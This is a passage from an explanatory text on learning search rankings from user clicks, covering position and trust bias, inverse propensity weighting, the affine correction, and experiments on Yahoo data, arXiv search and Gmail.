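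Even an accurate count of preferences can overstate the evidence. At the Cornell library, 7,429 clicks produced 120,134 preferences, or about 16 per click. All the preferences from one click favour the same document, so a mistaken click can make many of them wrong at once. At 16 per click, 10,000 preferences for or against a document could come from about 600 clicks. If each click is right 52% of the time and its preferences are all right or all wrong together, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If the 10,000 preferences were independent and each was right 52% of the time, the majority would almost always be right.

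The simulation is favourable to learning because the program draws each searcher's estimate of a summary separately. One person's misreading does not make the next person's more likely, and no document has a summary that misleads everyone. In effect, the click noise in the experiment averages out, so the results cannot show how Osmot would perform if many searchers misread the same summary in the same way.

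### Trust in high ranks

The simulation did include one error that searchers shared. To imitate people who trust the search engine, the researchers made each summary look more relevant by an amount proportional to 1 divided by its rank. If the first result gained 0.3, for example, the second would gain 0.15 and the third 0.1. This bias had no lasting effect on the ranking Osmot learned, and Radlinski and Joachims concluded that even strongly biased clicks can be useful training data.

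Much of this resistance comes from the rule that a clicked result is preferred to the unclicked results above it. Trust mostly adds clicks at the top of the list, and under this rule a click on the first result produces no preference within its own page. The preferences that remain are more reliable. In the example, if a searcher with a threshold of 0.6 passes over the first result and clicks the third, then before the gains were added, the first summary must have looked no more than 0.3 relevant and the third more than 0.5. The searcher rejected the first result despite its advantage, so the third probably looked better by a wide margin.

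The same holds for any threshold. Let A be the higher result and B the lower, let x be how relevant each looks before the gain, and let a and b be their gains, with a larger than b. If the searcher rejects A as below the threshold and clicks B, then x(A) + a is at most the threshold and x(B) + b is above it. So x(B) − x(A) > a − b > 0, which means B looked more relevant than A before the gains. Trust reduces the number of such preferences, but those that remain still favor the better result.

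Query chains also help, because a searcher who rejects a whole page of results and then finds something with another query provides evidence against the top two results from the first query.

The rule that a clicked first result beats an unclicked second lacks this protection. Trust leads more people to click the first result, and each of those clicks can count as a preference for the engine's existing order. Radlinski and Joachims noted that this rule produces far fewer preferences than the other rule, which limits the damage.

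Another weakness of Osmot is that it never compares two results that the user clicked. Suppose everyone clicks a poor first result out of trust, comes back disappointed, and clicks a good third result. Osmot records a preference for the third over the second, and its rule about the first two results can add a preference for the first over the second. It records no preference between the first and the third. In the simulation, some searchers had high thresholds and would skip the first result unless trust made it look much better, so evidence against it could still accumulate. If almost everyone clicked the first result, Osmot would collect little evidence against it.

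The Cornell students' clicks suggest that assuming a later click beats an earlier one is not a reliable remedy. Joachims and colleagues found that this assumption matched the judges' opinion of the summaries only 46.9% of the time. It matched their opinion of the pages themselves 64.3% of the time, which fits the idea that some students came back from a disappointing page and chose another.

The trust result is also weaker than it sounds because of how the researchers measured success. Trust most affects which result comes first, but they measured only the relevance of the best document in the top five. A ranking with the best document first would get the same score as one with it fifth. Osmot could therefore have left a trusted but mediocre result on top, and the reported figures would not have shown it. A measure such as nDCG, which gives more credit when relevant documents rank higher,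 would have been a harder test.

The researchers tested another explanation for the many clicks on top results, which is that some people accept the first result that looks partly relevant. They raised or lowered every searcher's threshold by a constant, and Osmot performed about equally well over a reasonable range of constants.

### Searchers who see only a few results

In another test, Radlinski and Joachims varied the searchers' patience, so that about 3%, 7%, 15% or 23% of them looked past the fifth result. This made no significant difference to the first few rounds of training, but improvement levelled off sooner when searchers looked at fewer results.

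Query chains probably explain the early success. A document that nobody would reach at rank 40 for one query may be at rank 2 for the next, where a click can link it to the words of both queries. With 4,000 searchers each choosing their own words, many documents appear near the top for some query. Once Osmot has learned from those, the remaining good documents are the ones that no common query brings up, so passive observation produces no evidence about them. More searches of the same kind do not remove this selection bias.

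In the simulation, the current ranking alone determined what was shown. Radlinski and Joachims (2007) tested an engine that chose rankings in order to learn more from them, and found that this substantially outperformed both passive observation and random changes to the results.

Because Osmot depends on query chains, the researchers also varied how often unsuccessful searchers tried another query, which had a small but visible effect. They suspected that the true effect was larger, because real people learn from the results how to write better queries. In the eye-tracking study, when a judge preferred the top result of one query in a chain to that of another, the preferred result came from the later query 70% of the time. The simulated searchers could not improve their queries, because they drew every query from the topic in the same way. Making their later queries longer had no discernible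 effect.

### The invented documents and the single learner

Relevance is simpler in the simulation than in real searches. A document is relevant because it contains words from a topic, and everyone interested in the topic values it equally. The simulation includes people who type "jaguar" and want different things, such as the car or the animal, but not people who both want the car and disagree about which page is best. It also has no websites that use misleading titles to attract clicks, and no one who clicks on a page to promote it. In *Query Chains*, Radlinski and Joachims named malicious clicks as a subject for later work.

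The experiments also tested only Osmot. Without a second learner trained on the same clicks, we can't tell how much of the robustness came from the preference rules, how much from the constraint on the rank weights, and how much from most of the noise being independent. Naive click training would have been a useful comparison, especially in the test of trust, because naive training counts the extra clicks at the top as votes for the results there.

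Osmot's design also limits how far the results apply to other engines. Because it learns a separate weight for each word and document, it can correct one document without affecting the rest, but it cannot apply what it has learned to a new document. A learner based on shared features, such as the length of a page or the number of links to it, can generalise to documents nobody has clicked, but it can also spread a mistake across all of them. The results also depend on the original ranking, which only matched words, so even poor data could improve it. A strong production ranker can improve less and degrade more. Later simulations, covered in a separate section, used stronger rankers.

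## Weighting clicks by the chance that a result was seen

Osmot dealt with position bias by learning only from comparisons that the bias was unlikely to reverse, so it ignored much of what people clicked. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, used every click and corrected for the bias. They divided each click by its propensity, which is the chance that the user examined the result given where the engine showed it. Survey statisticians have long weighted answers in a similar way. If a survey reaches only one in three people in a group, each answer from that group counts three times.

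### The estimate

To train a ranker, a learning algorithm needs a way to compare rankings. Joachims and colleagues scored a ranking by its loss, which is the sum of the ranks of the relevant results, so a lower loss is better. If the relevant results are at ranks 1 and 4, the loss is 5.

For one search and one document d, let

- r(d) be 1 if the user would judge d relevant, and 0 otherwise
- e(d) be 1 if the user examines d, and 0 otherwise
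- p(d) be the propensity, the probability that e(d) is 1 given where the production ranker placed d
- rank(d) be the position of d in the new ranking that we want to score.

Leave click noise aside for now, so that the user clicks d exactly when both r(d) and e(d) are 1. The click c(d) is then e(d) × r(d). The true loss and its estimate from clicks are

true loss = Σ rank(d) × r(d)

estimate = Σ rank(d) × c(d) / p(d)

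We don't know which results the user examined, but we can work out what the estimate comes to on average:

1. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, which gives Σ rank(d) × average of c(d) / p(d).
2. Since c(d) = e(d) × r(d), and r(d) is fixed for this user, this equals Σ rank(d) × r(d) × average of e(d) / p(d).
3. The average of e(d) is the probability that it equals 1, which is p(d). This gives Σ rank(d) × r(d) × p(d) / p(d).
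4. The propensities cancel and leave Σ rank(d) × r(d), the true loss.

The estimate for a single search can be far off, but its errors average out over many searches. Unclicked results add nothing to the sum, because c(d) is zero for them. The algorithm therefore doesn't need to distinguish unclicked results that the user rejected from those the user didn't see.

Results A and B from the first section show the effect. In 1,000 searches, A (relevance 0.3, seen by everyone at rank 1) gets about 300 clicks, and B (relevance 0.6, seen by one user in three at rank 3) gets about 200. Each click on A counts once and each click on B counts three times, so the weighted totals are 300 and 600. The table gives the average loss per search for the existing order and for one that swaps A and B. (The result at rank 2 stays where it is, so we can leave it out.)

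| Order | True loss | Estimate from raw clicks | Estimate from weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first, B third | 2.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| B first, A third | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

Weighting the clicks corrects their bias toward the existing order, so they favour the better order instead. With only 100 searches, weighted clicks put B ahead about 99% of the time.

### From weighted clicks to a ranker

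Joachims and colleagues built the weights into a ranking SVM, the kind of learner that Osmot used. Their version, Propensity SVM-Rank, compares each clicked document with every other candidate for the query, typically a few hundred. As in Osmot, the SVM adds up the shortfalls from these comparisons. The total is at least the number of documents ranked above the clicked one, so reducing it tends to move the clicked document up. The SVM divides each click's total by that click's propensity.

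A clicked document can fairly be compared with others that the user never saw, because any relevant ones collect clicks of their own in other searches. Those clicks get larger weights to make up for the documents being seen less often.

The weighted method also counts clicks on the top result, which removes the flaw that could lead Osmot's main rule to reverse a list. In the earlier example, where 90 people wanted the top result and 10 wanted the one below, it counts all 100 clicks, so it keeps the order without any special constraint.

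The method also works when no query occurs twice. Many earlier click models estimated how relevant a result was to a query by pooling the clicks of everyone who had typed that query, which is impossible for rare queries or for searches of someone's own files. Joachims and colleagues use the click model only to weight individual clicks, and the SVM then learns what the clicked documents have in common across different queries.

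### Conditions for the estimate to be right

Every relevant result must have some chance of being seen, or its term will be missing from the sum. Selection bias often breaks this condition when an engine shows only the first few results. *Learning from User Interactions with Rankings* (2020) points out that the production ranker would have to be nearly perfect to fit every relevant result into only a few places.

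An engine can meet this condition by varying the results it shows, as long as it accounts for the variation when computing the weights. Suppose a document appears in one search out of five, in a position that 40% of users examine. Its propensity is then 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so each click on it counts 12.5 times. *Policy-Aware Unbiased Learning to Rank for Top-k Rankings* (Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2020) tested this kind of correction in simulations. When the engine showed only five results, a learner using ordinary weights fell short of the best possible ranking, even if the engine chose the five partly at random. With the corrected weights, the learner reached that ranking, but it needed more clicks than when users could see the whole list.

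The propensities must also be correct, at least relative to one another. If all of them are half their true size, every ranking's estimated loss doubles and the best ranking stays the same. If only some are wrong, clicks at some positions get too much weight.

Finally, the propensities must depend only on things the engine records. Suppose that people on phones see fewer results than people on desktop computers, and that the engine does not record which device each person used. The engine then has to use an average propensity, which is too high for queries that people type mostly on phones.

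### Measuring propensities by swapping results

The share of clicks at each rank is a poor measure of how many people look there, because good rankers put better results near the top. To separate the two effects, Joachims and colleagues proposed a small experiment on live searches:

1. For a random share of searches, the engine swaps the top result with the one at rank k.
2. It records how often users click the original top result when it stays at rank 1, and how often they click it at rank k.
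3. It divides the second click rate by the first.

Suppose that users click the original top results 40% of the time at rank 1 and 8% of the time at rank 5. Because the engine chose at random which ones to move to rank 5, the results in both groups are equally relevant on average. The drop must come from fewer people looking, so users examine rank 5 one fifth as often as rank 1. The engine repeats this comparison for other values of k. The comparisons don't measure how many people examine rank 1, but only relative propensities matter.

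Careless clicks do not distort the measured ratio if they are equally common at every position, because they raise both click rates in the same proportion.

The experiment makes search worse for some users, who find the best result far down the page. But it needs to cover only a small part of the traffic, and the clicks used for training can come from ordinary searches. A less disruptive version swaps neighbouring results to estimate how often users look at each rank relative to the one above, then multiplies these ratios to compare ranks further apart. If rank 2 gets 60% as many looks as rank 1, and rank 3 gets 70% as many as rank 2, then rank 3 gets 42% as many as rank 1.

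Companies often have suitable data already. When an engine tests two rankers on randomly chosen users, the rankers often place the same document at different ranks, which amounts to a swap. Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions*, tried this on arXiv's full-text search engine and collected about 25,600 clicks. Half of the queries went to a deliberate swap experiment and half to three ordinary rankers. The two methods gave similar propensities, and the estimates from the ordinary rankers were considerably more precise. On Google Drive, the same approach came close to the results of a swap experiment, although the two rankers there agreed on the top five results for 75% of queries. Raw click rates gave the worst estimates of the methods compared. (Other methods estimate propensities from the log of a single ranker, and a later section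 tests them.)

Measured propensities have uses besides weighting clicks. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) describes how researchers at a large consumer marketplace estimated propensities by swapping random pairs of results. Their ranker used each result's past success rate as a feature, and correcting this rate for position improved the ranking before they had changed how they trained on clicks. They also used the estimates in a pilot tool that showed professionals on the site how a change in rank would affect how many customers contacted them.

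### Why click noise leaves the best ranker unchanged

So far we have assumed that people click every relevant result they examine and nothing else. Joachims and colleagues instead assumed that users click an examined result with probability ε₊ if it is relevant and ε₋ if it is not.

Weighting still removes the effect of examination, so a document's weighted clicks now average ε₊ if it is relevant and ε₋ if it is not. Both cases fit the expression ε₋ + (ε₊ − ε₋) × r(d). To compare two rankers, let δ(d) be the rank that the first gives to d minus the rank that the second gives it. The true difference between their losses is Σ δ(d) × r(d). The estimated difference is, on average,

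Σ δ(d) × [ε₋ + (ε₊ − ε₋) × r(d)]

= ε₋ × Σ δ(d) + (ε₊ − ε₋) × Σ δ(d) × r(d)

= (ε₊ − ε₋) × Σ δ(d) × r(d)

The first term disappears because both rankers order the same documents. With ten documents, both use the ranks 1 to 10, which add up to 55, so the differences in rank sum to zero. This leaves the true difference multiplied by ε₊ − ε₋. If people who examine a result are more likely to click it when it is relevant, this factor is positive, and the better ranker still has the lower estimated loss.

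Suppose again that users click 10% of the irrelevant results they examine. The weighted click rates for A and B become 0.37 and 0.64. The estimated loss is 2.29 with A first and 1.75 with B first. Both losses are too high, but they differ by 0.54, exactly 90% of the true difference of 0.6.

The step that removes the first term requires the false-click rate to be the same at every position, because we can take ε₋ outside the sum only if it is constant. If people click irrelevant results more readily near the top, as trust bias implies, the documents that the production ranker placed there keep extra weighted clicks, and the estimate is biased towards rankers that leave them there. The next section addresses this problem. Enticing summaries also invalidate the step, because they give some documents a higher false-click rate than others.

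The proof also applies to the sum of ranks, while the SVM minimises an upper bound on that sum. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that the SVM will cope equally well with noise, which is one reason to test the SVM.

### Simulations with Yahoo's data

Joachims and colleagues simulated clicks on the Yahoo collection of graded documents described in the first section. They treated grades 3 and 4 as relevant and the rest as irrelevant. They trained an ordinary ranking SVM on 1% of the training grades to serve as the production ranker. Simulated users examined rank k with probability (1/k)^η, where a larger η means a stronger position bias. With η = 1, the standard setting, users examined rank 10 one time in ten. Users clicked every relevant result they examined and 10% of the irrelevant ones, so about a third of all clicks were on irrelevant results.

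The researchers trained one SVM on weighted clicks and another on raw clicks. They compared both with an SVM trained on all the grades in the training set, which represents the best such a learner could do. As the number of clicks grew, the weighted-click SVM approached this limit. The raw-click SVM hardly improved, because its main error was position bias, which more clicks do not reduce. In another test, five times as many clicks improved the weighted-click SVM but had no effect on the raw-click one.

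The weighted SVM's lead over the naive one grew as the researchers added noise by raising the share of examined irrelevant results that users clicked from zero to 30%. At 30%, 59.8% of all clicks fell on irrelevant documents, because users examined about five irrelevant results for every relevant one. Learning from these clicks was still possible because an examined relevant result was more than three times as likely to get a click as an examined irrelevant one.

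These tests gave the method favourable conditions. The clicks came from the same model that the correction assumes, and false clicks were equally common at every position. The propensities were exactly right except where the researchers changed them on purpose. The results confirm that the SVM works under these conditions, but not that real searchers' behaviour meets them. The production ranker was also weak, which left a lot of room for improvement (later retests used stronger rankers).

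### Variance and clipping

With few clicks, the naive SVM did better than the weighted one. A result that few people see gets few clicks, and each click gets a large weight, so chance has a large effect on the total. Suppose a result has relevance 0.6 and one user in ten examines it. After 20 searches, there is a 29% chance that nobody has clicked it, in which case its estimated relevance is 0. Each click raises the estimate by 0.5.

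Statisticians measure this scatter by the variance. For a result with relevance r and propensity p, the weighted click in one search has variance r/p − r². If r is 0.6, the variance is 0.24 when every user sees the result, 1.44 when one in three does, and 5.64 when one in ten does. The engine therefore needs six times as many searches to measure B at rank 3 as it would if everyone saw B, and more than 23 times as many at a rank that one user in ten examines. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that small propensities increase the variance because the variance formula divides by the square of the propensity. The lower number of clicks offsets only part of this increase.

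A common remedy is clipping, which sets a minimum propensity τ and raises any smaller value to it. This limits the weight of a single click to 1/τ but brings back some position bias. With τ = 0.5, a click on B counts twice instead of three times. B's weighted total in 1,000 searches falls from 600 to 400, still above A's 300, and its variance falls by more than half. If τ is above 2/3, A's total is again higher than B's, and τ = 1 is the same as naive training.

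In the Yahoo simulation, clipping improved the weighted SVM when there were few clicks. The researchers chose τ by testing each value on separate simulated clicks. With small data sets, there were too few of these separate clicks to identify reliably when naive training would have been best.

### Wrong propensities

Joachims and colleagues also deliberately gave the SVM wrong propensities. They simulated users with η = 1 but computed the SVM's weights from a different value. When the SVM used a lower η, and so overestimated the small propensities, it still did better than naive training. Underestimating them could seriously harm its performance.

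| η used for the weights | Weight of a click at rank 3 | Weight of a click at rank 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive training) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 1 (correct) | 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 100 |

An η of 0.5 corrects only part of the bias, but enough to put B above A. An η of 2 overcorrects. At rank 3, a result with relevance 0.15 would be clicked by 5% of users. An η of 2 would give those clicks a weight of 9, raising the result's estimated relevance to 0.45 and placing it above A, which is twice as relevant. At rank 10, one careless click would count as much as 100 clicks at the top. When propensities are uncertain, an engine should therefore use higher estimates, as clipping does.

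### The live test

Joachims and colleagues then tried the method on real searchers. They used arXiv's full-text search, according to a summary of the work by Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2018), which has the same title. Its production ranker scored documents on 1,000 features with hand-set weights.

For seven days, the researchers swapped the top result with one chosen at random from the first 21 positions. The lowest propensity they estimated was about 0.12, so no click got a weight above about eight. They gave every rank below 21 the same propensity as rank 21. This probably overestimates how many people look that far down, which is safer than underestimating it. But they also smoothed the estimates by mixing in the ordinary click rate at each rank. That rate falls partly because results lower down are less relevant, so the smoothing may have made some propensities too low.

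The training data came from 21 days of ordinary searches. The researchers trained on 5,437 clicks from the first 16 days and used 1,755 clicks from the last five to choose the SVM's settings. They then trained the final rankers on all 21 days and compared them on live queries using interleaving.

| Weighted SVM against | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production ranker | 87 | 48 | 83 |
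| Naive SVM | 95 | 60 | 102 |

Leaving out ties, the weighted SVM won 64% of queries against the production ranker and 61% against the naive SVM. Chance alone would rarely produce such results (p = 0.001 and p = 0.006), but the tests were small, so the true shares could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 73% against the production ranker and from 54% to 69% against the naive SVM. The comparison with the naive SVM is more informative because the two SVMs learned from the same clicks and differed only in the weights. The researchers did not report a test of the naive SVM against the production ranker, so we can't tell whether training on raw clicks would have improved this engine.

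Because interleaving counts clicks, enticing summaries could also have affected these results.

### Searchers who look further than others

The position-based model gives everyone the same chance of examining a given rank, although people read results pages in different ways. *Eye-Tracking Reveals the Personal Styles for Search Result Evaluation* (2005) divided 28 people into economic evaluators, who decided quickly on little information, and exhaustive evaluators, who looked at more before acting. Dumais, Buscher and Cutrell also found distinct groups in *Individual Differences In Gaze Patterns For Web Search*, which tracked people's gaze across whole results pages, including the advertisements.

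These differences cause errors only when the people who type a particular query read differently from everyone else. If patient and impatient readers type the same queries in the same proportions, the average propensity is right for every query, and the derivation holds. Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank*, give the example of a query that only one user types. This user examines the second result with probability 0.5, compared with 0.4 for the average user. Both examine the first result with probability 0.9. The engine weights clicks on the second result by 2.5 when it should weight them by 2, so it overestimates that result's relevance by a quarter. If the true relevances were 0.45 for the first result and 0.40 for the second, the estimates would be 0.45 and 0.50, which would rank the results in the wrong order. More searches by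 the same user would not correct this error.

One remedy is to give each user a separate set of propensities. This is unbiased, but the weights become very large for users who rarely look down the page. Niu and colleagues proposed averaging the propensities of the users who type a given query, weighted by how often each user types it.

To compare the two remedies, take a result with relevance 0.5 at rank 5. Half of the searches come from patient users, who examine rank 5 with probability 0.8, and half from impatient users, who examine it with probability 0.05. In 1,000 searches, patient users click the result about 200 times and impatient users 12 or 13 times. With separate propensities, each patient user's click counts 1.25 times and each impatient user's click counts 20 times, so the impatient users' few clicks make up about half of the estimate. With Niu and colleagues' method, the propensity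 is 0.425 for everyone and each click counts about 2.4 times. Both methods estimate the relevance at 0.5 on average, but the typical error is about 0.07 with separate propensities and 0.03 with the shared one.

Niu and colleagues tested the idea on a million simulated searches by ten groups of users, whose position bias ranged from none to very strong. They used documents and grades from Yahoo and from Baidu, the Chinese search engine. The table gives nDCG@5 for a neural network trained with each kind of weight. For the middle column, they estimated the propensities from the simulated clicks instead of using the true values.

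| Propensities used for the weights | Yahoo, true propensities | Yahoo, estimated propensities | Baidu, true propensities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (naive training) | 0.6714 | 0.6714 | 0.5215 |
| Average over all users | 0.6774 | 0.6585 | 0.5323 |
| Separate for each group | 0.6903 | 0.6903 | 0.5405 |
| Average over those who typed the query | 0.7056 | 0.6998 | 0.5464 |
| Trained on judges' grades instead of clicks | 0.7125 | 0.7125 | 0.5437 |

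When reading habits and queries go together, weighting by the overall average gains little over naive training. With estimated propensities it did worse than using no weights at all. Averaging over the people who typed the query recovered most of the remaining gap to a ranker trained on grades. (On Baidu's data it scored slightly higher than that ranker, but the difference was not statistically significant.)

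*Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation* (Fang, Agarwal and Joachims, 2018) lets the propensity depend on the circumstances of the search, such as the length of the query. Niu and colleagues adapted this approach to use each user's group, and their version scored 0.6812 on the Yahoo data with estimated propensities. They attribute the lower score to the high variance of weighting each search separately.

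They also tested their method on 299,417 real searches by 5,168 users of a commercial search engine, and it again did better than the alternatives. This evidence is weaker because only 360 queries had grades, and the researchers used generative AI to help assign them. The log also contained only about two searches per distinct query, so for most queries the engine had little information about who types them.

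The shared propensity works only if everyone agrees on which results are relevant to a query, an assumption that separate propensities do not need. Suppose that 80% of the patient users in the example want the result at rank 5, but only 20% of the impatient ones do. The true average is still 0.5, but the patient users now click the result 320 times and the impatient ones 5 times, and the shared propensity turns these clicks into an estimate of 0.76. The estimate is too high because patient users supply most of the clicks, so their preferences count for more. Separate propensities would still give 0.5, but with a lot of scatter, because the estimate for half of the users would rely on five clicks. Niu and colleagues leave differences in taste to future work.

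## When a high position makes people click bad results

In the proof that weighting works despite click noise, ε₋, the chance that someone who examines an irrelevant result clicks it, is the same at every rank. Trust bias makes this chance higher near the top, so we write it as ε₋(k) for rank k. The false clicks then no longer cancel when we compare two rankers.

Suppose that ε₋ is 45% at rank 1 and 10% at rank 5, and that one ranker keeps the production order while another swaps the results at these two ranks. The first ranker's rank minus the second's is 1 − 5 = −4 for the top result and 5 − 1 = 4 for the lower one, so false clicks add −4 × 0.45 + 4 × 0.10 = −1.4 to the estimated difference in loss. This favors the production order by 1.4 ranks per search regardless of which results people prefer, and more searches do not reduce the bias.

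### An irrelevant result that wins

Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, added trust to the position-based model. If θ(k) is the probability that a user examines rank k, ε₊(k) is the chance that someone who examines a relevant result there clicks it, and r is the result's relevance, then

P(click) = θ(k) × [ε₊(k) × r + ε₋(k) × (1 − r)]

Take an engine with these values:

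| | Users who examine it | Click if relevant | Click if irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 100% | 95% | 45% |
| Rank 5 | 30% | 80% | 10% |

Result X is irrelevant and stands at rank 1. Result Y has relevance 0.4 and stands at rank 5. Their click rates are

- X: 1 × 0.45 = 0.45
- Y: 0.3 × (0.80 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 0.6) = 0.114

Inverse propensity weighting gives 0.45 for X and 0.114 / 0.3 = 0.38 for Y, so X scores higher although nobody wants it. If clicks on the two results are independent, Y scores higher about 27% of the time after 100 searches, but only about 3% after 1,000.

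### Why different weights do not help

Joachims and colleagues had suggested that suitable propensities could account for trust bias as well as position bias. One reason to think so is that when a search engine swaps results to measure propensities, a result that moves down loses clicks both because fewer people look at it and because people trust it less. The measured ratio therefore includes both effects.

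In our example, suppose the swapped results have an average relevance of 0.4. Users click them 65% of the time at rank 1 and 11.4% at rank 5. The ratio is about 0.175, so each click at rank 5 would count 5.7 times instead of 3.3. The table shows the scores that results of different relevance would get.

| True relevance | Score at rank 1 | Score at rank 5, weight 3.3 | Score at rank 5, weight 5.7 |
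|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 1.13 |

With the larger weight from the swap experiment, a result of average relevance gets the same score at both ranks, and Y now beats X. But the weight is right only for average results. Irrelevant results still score higher at the top, and very relevant ones now score higher further down.

Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke proved in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) that no choice of weights removes trust bias. A weight multiplies a click rate, so if irrelevant results get some clicks, no positive weight can bring their score down to zero. This would do no harm if rank didn't affect the score of either irrelevant or relevant results. One weight per rank can achieve that only if the ratio of ε₋ to ε₊ is the same at every rank, as it is when click noise doesn't depend on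 position. Here the ratio is 0.47 at rank 1 and 0.125 at rank 5.

### The affine correction

The remedy is to subtract the false clicks before dividing. The click model can be rearranged as

P(click) = a_k × r + b_k

where b_k = θ(k) × ε₋(k) is the click rate of an irrelevant result at rank k, and a_k = θ(k) × [ε₊(k) − ε₋(k)] is how much higher the rate is for a relevant one. Mathematicians call such a relationship affine, which means that its graph is a straight line that need not pass through zero. Each time the engine shows a result at rank k, it records

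(click − b_k) / a_k

where click is 1 or 0, and then averages these values. Since the average of the clicks is a_k × r + b_k, subtracting b_k and dividing by a_k leaves r.

In the example, a is 0.50 and b is 0.45 at rank 1, while a is 0.21 and b is 0.03 at rank 5. The corrected scores are

- X: (0.45 − 0.45) / 0.50 = 0
- Y: (0.114 − 0.03) / 0.21 = 0.40

Both are the true relevances. After 100 searches, Y is ahead about 99% of the time.

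Unlike weighting, this correction also uses results that people did not click, so the engine has to log every result it shows. At rank 1, a click counts as 1.1 and a missing click as −0.9, because clicks are expected there and the lack of one is evidence against the result. At rank 5, a click counts as about 4.6 and a missing click as only −0.14, because most users never looked at the result. If b_k is zero at every rank, the method is the same as inverse propensity weighting.

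The correction increases the variance because it divides by a_k instead of θ(k). Measuring Y's score to a given precision takes about twice as many searches as with weighting alone, and measuring X's takes four times as many. The values of a_k and b_k also have to be right. If b at rank 1 were mistakenly estimated as 0.20, X would score (0.45 − 0.20) / 0.50 = 0.50 and again score higher than Y.

Vardasbi and colleagues tested the correction on simulated clicks, using graded documents from Yahoo and Microsoft. It came closer to the best possible ranking than earlier methods did. Because the simulated clicks followed the same model that the correction assumes, the result supports the mathematics but is not evidence that real users behave this way.

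### Measuring trust in Gmail and Google Drive

Agarwal and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, estimated trust from real searches in Gmail and Google Drive. They used two weeks of logs from May 2018, with about 10 million queries from each service and a smaller set from especially active Gmail users. The search box showed five or six results while the user typed and disappeared after one click.

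The swap experiment could not supply the estimates, because it gives one ratio per rank and the model has more than one unknown. The researchers instead used expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps:

1. From the current estimates, the algorithm computes how likely it is that the user examined each result and that the result was relevant. With the numbers in our example, a clicked result of relevance 0.4 was relevant to that user with probability 0.38 / 0.65 = 58% at rank 1, and 0.32 / 0.38 = 84% at rank 5.
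2. From these probabilities, it computes new estimates of θ, ε₊ and ε₋ for each rank, and goes back to the first step.

Because people search their own mail and files, the same query and document rarely appear together more than once. The researchers therefore trained decision trees to predict relevance from features of the query and document, so that the algorithm could combine evidence from many users.

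The estimates were consistent with people trusting highly ranked results. At every rank, people were more likely to click a result they had examined if it was relevant. This click rate barely changed with rank for relevant results, but for irrelevant results it was much higher at the top and fell most steeply in Google Drive. Most of the noise therefore came from clicks on bad results in high positions, not from good results that people overlooked.

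On the second week's data, the model with trust predicted clicks slightly better than the ordinary position-based model in all three sets. For general Gmail users, the average log-likelihood rose from −0.364 to −0.351, so the typical probability the model gave to what a user actually did rose from about 69.5% to 70.4%.

The new model also gave higher estimates than the old one of how often people look at lower results. The clicks alone cannot establish that these estimates are right, because the formula contains θ only in the products θ × ε₊ and θ × ε₋. If 30% of users examine rank 5 and click at rates of 80% and 10%, the log looks the same as if 40% examine it and click at rates of 60% and 7.5%. θ is therefore not identifiable, meaning that the data and the model's assumptions do not determine a single value for it. The Cornell eye-tracking data, in which students often glanced at the result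 below the one they clicked, give the higher estimates some independent support. The affine correction avoids the identifiability problem because a_k and b_k don't depend on how the algorithm divides the products.

Another weakness is that the researchers discarded all searches without a click. Every remaining search had exactly one click, so a click on one result ruled out a click on any other. This conflicts with the model, which treats each result separately.

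### The live test in Gmail

The affine correction did not yet exist, so Agarwal and colleagues used a simpler one. They multiplied each click's usual weight by ε₊ / (ε₊ + ε₋), the chance that a clicked result is relevant if half of all results are. In our example, this gives X a score of 0.31 and Y a score of 0.34, which is the right order, but narrowly. A result of relevance 0.3 at rank 5 would still score below X. Since the method only changes the weights, the proof by Vardasbi and colleagues applies to it too.

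For several weeks in August 2018, the researchers compared three rankers on live Gmail searches, with about 100 million queries for each. They trained one with propensities from random swaps, one with propensities from the ordinary position-based model, and one with the trust correction. The table shows the change relative to the first ranker. Mean reciprocal rank gives a search 1 point for a click on the first result, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on.

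| Ranker | Mean reciprocal rank | Searches with a click |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary position-based model | +0.25% ± 0.39 | +0.26% ± 0.40 |
| With trust correction | +0.33% ± 0.29 | +0.33% ± 0.28 |

The trust correction did significantly better than the swap-based propensities. However, it beat the ordinary position-based model by less than 0.1 points, much less than the margins of error, so the test does not show that modelling trust caused the improvement. Both measures are also based on clicks, so they count a click on a trusted but useless result as a success.

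Tests on logged data could not settle the question either. When the researchers scored the rankers with each set of weights, every ranker came first, or tied for first, under the weights used to train it. The ranker trained naively on clicks trailed by only 0.2% to 0.5% under any of the corrected weights. These small differences suggest that better corrections would have done little to improve Gmail's ranking, at least by these measures.

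### The limits of unbiased correction

The affine correction extended the range of click behaviour that researchers could handle, but Oosterhuis (2022) proved in *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* that devising a new formula for each new bias can extend this range only so far. He started from the general form that nearly all such methods share and worked out what kind of clicks they could correct.

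Each time the engine shows a result, a method of this form records one number, f₁, if the user clicks and another, f₀, if not. Both numbers can depend on the rank and anything else about how the engine displayed the result. They cannot depend on the result's own relevance, which is what the method is meant to find. The estimate is the average of the recorded numbers. If users click with probability p, this average tends towards

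p × f₁ + (1 − p) × f₀ = f₀ + (f₁ − f₀) × p

For a given display, f₀ and f₁ are fixed, so the estimate plotted against p is a straight line. The estimate can equal the relevance for every result only if relevance and click probability are also related by a straight line, which is the affine model. Oosterhuis also proved that methods of this form are right on average if and only if they are right with unlimited data, so if click behaviour doesn't fit the model, more clicks will not make the estimates correct.

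The cascade model passes this test. If the user has a 70% chance of reaching a result without clicking anything above it, the click probability is 0.7 × r, which is a straight line in r. The 0.7 depends on the other results but not on this one.

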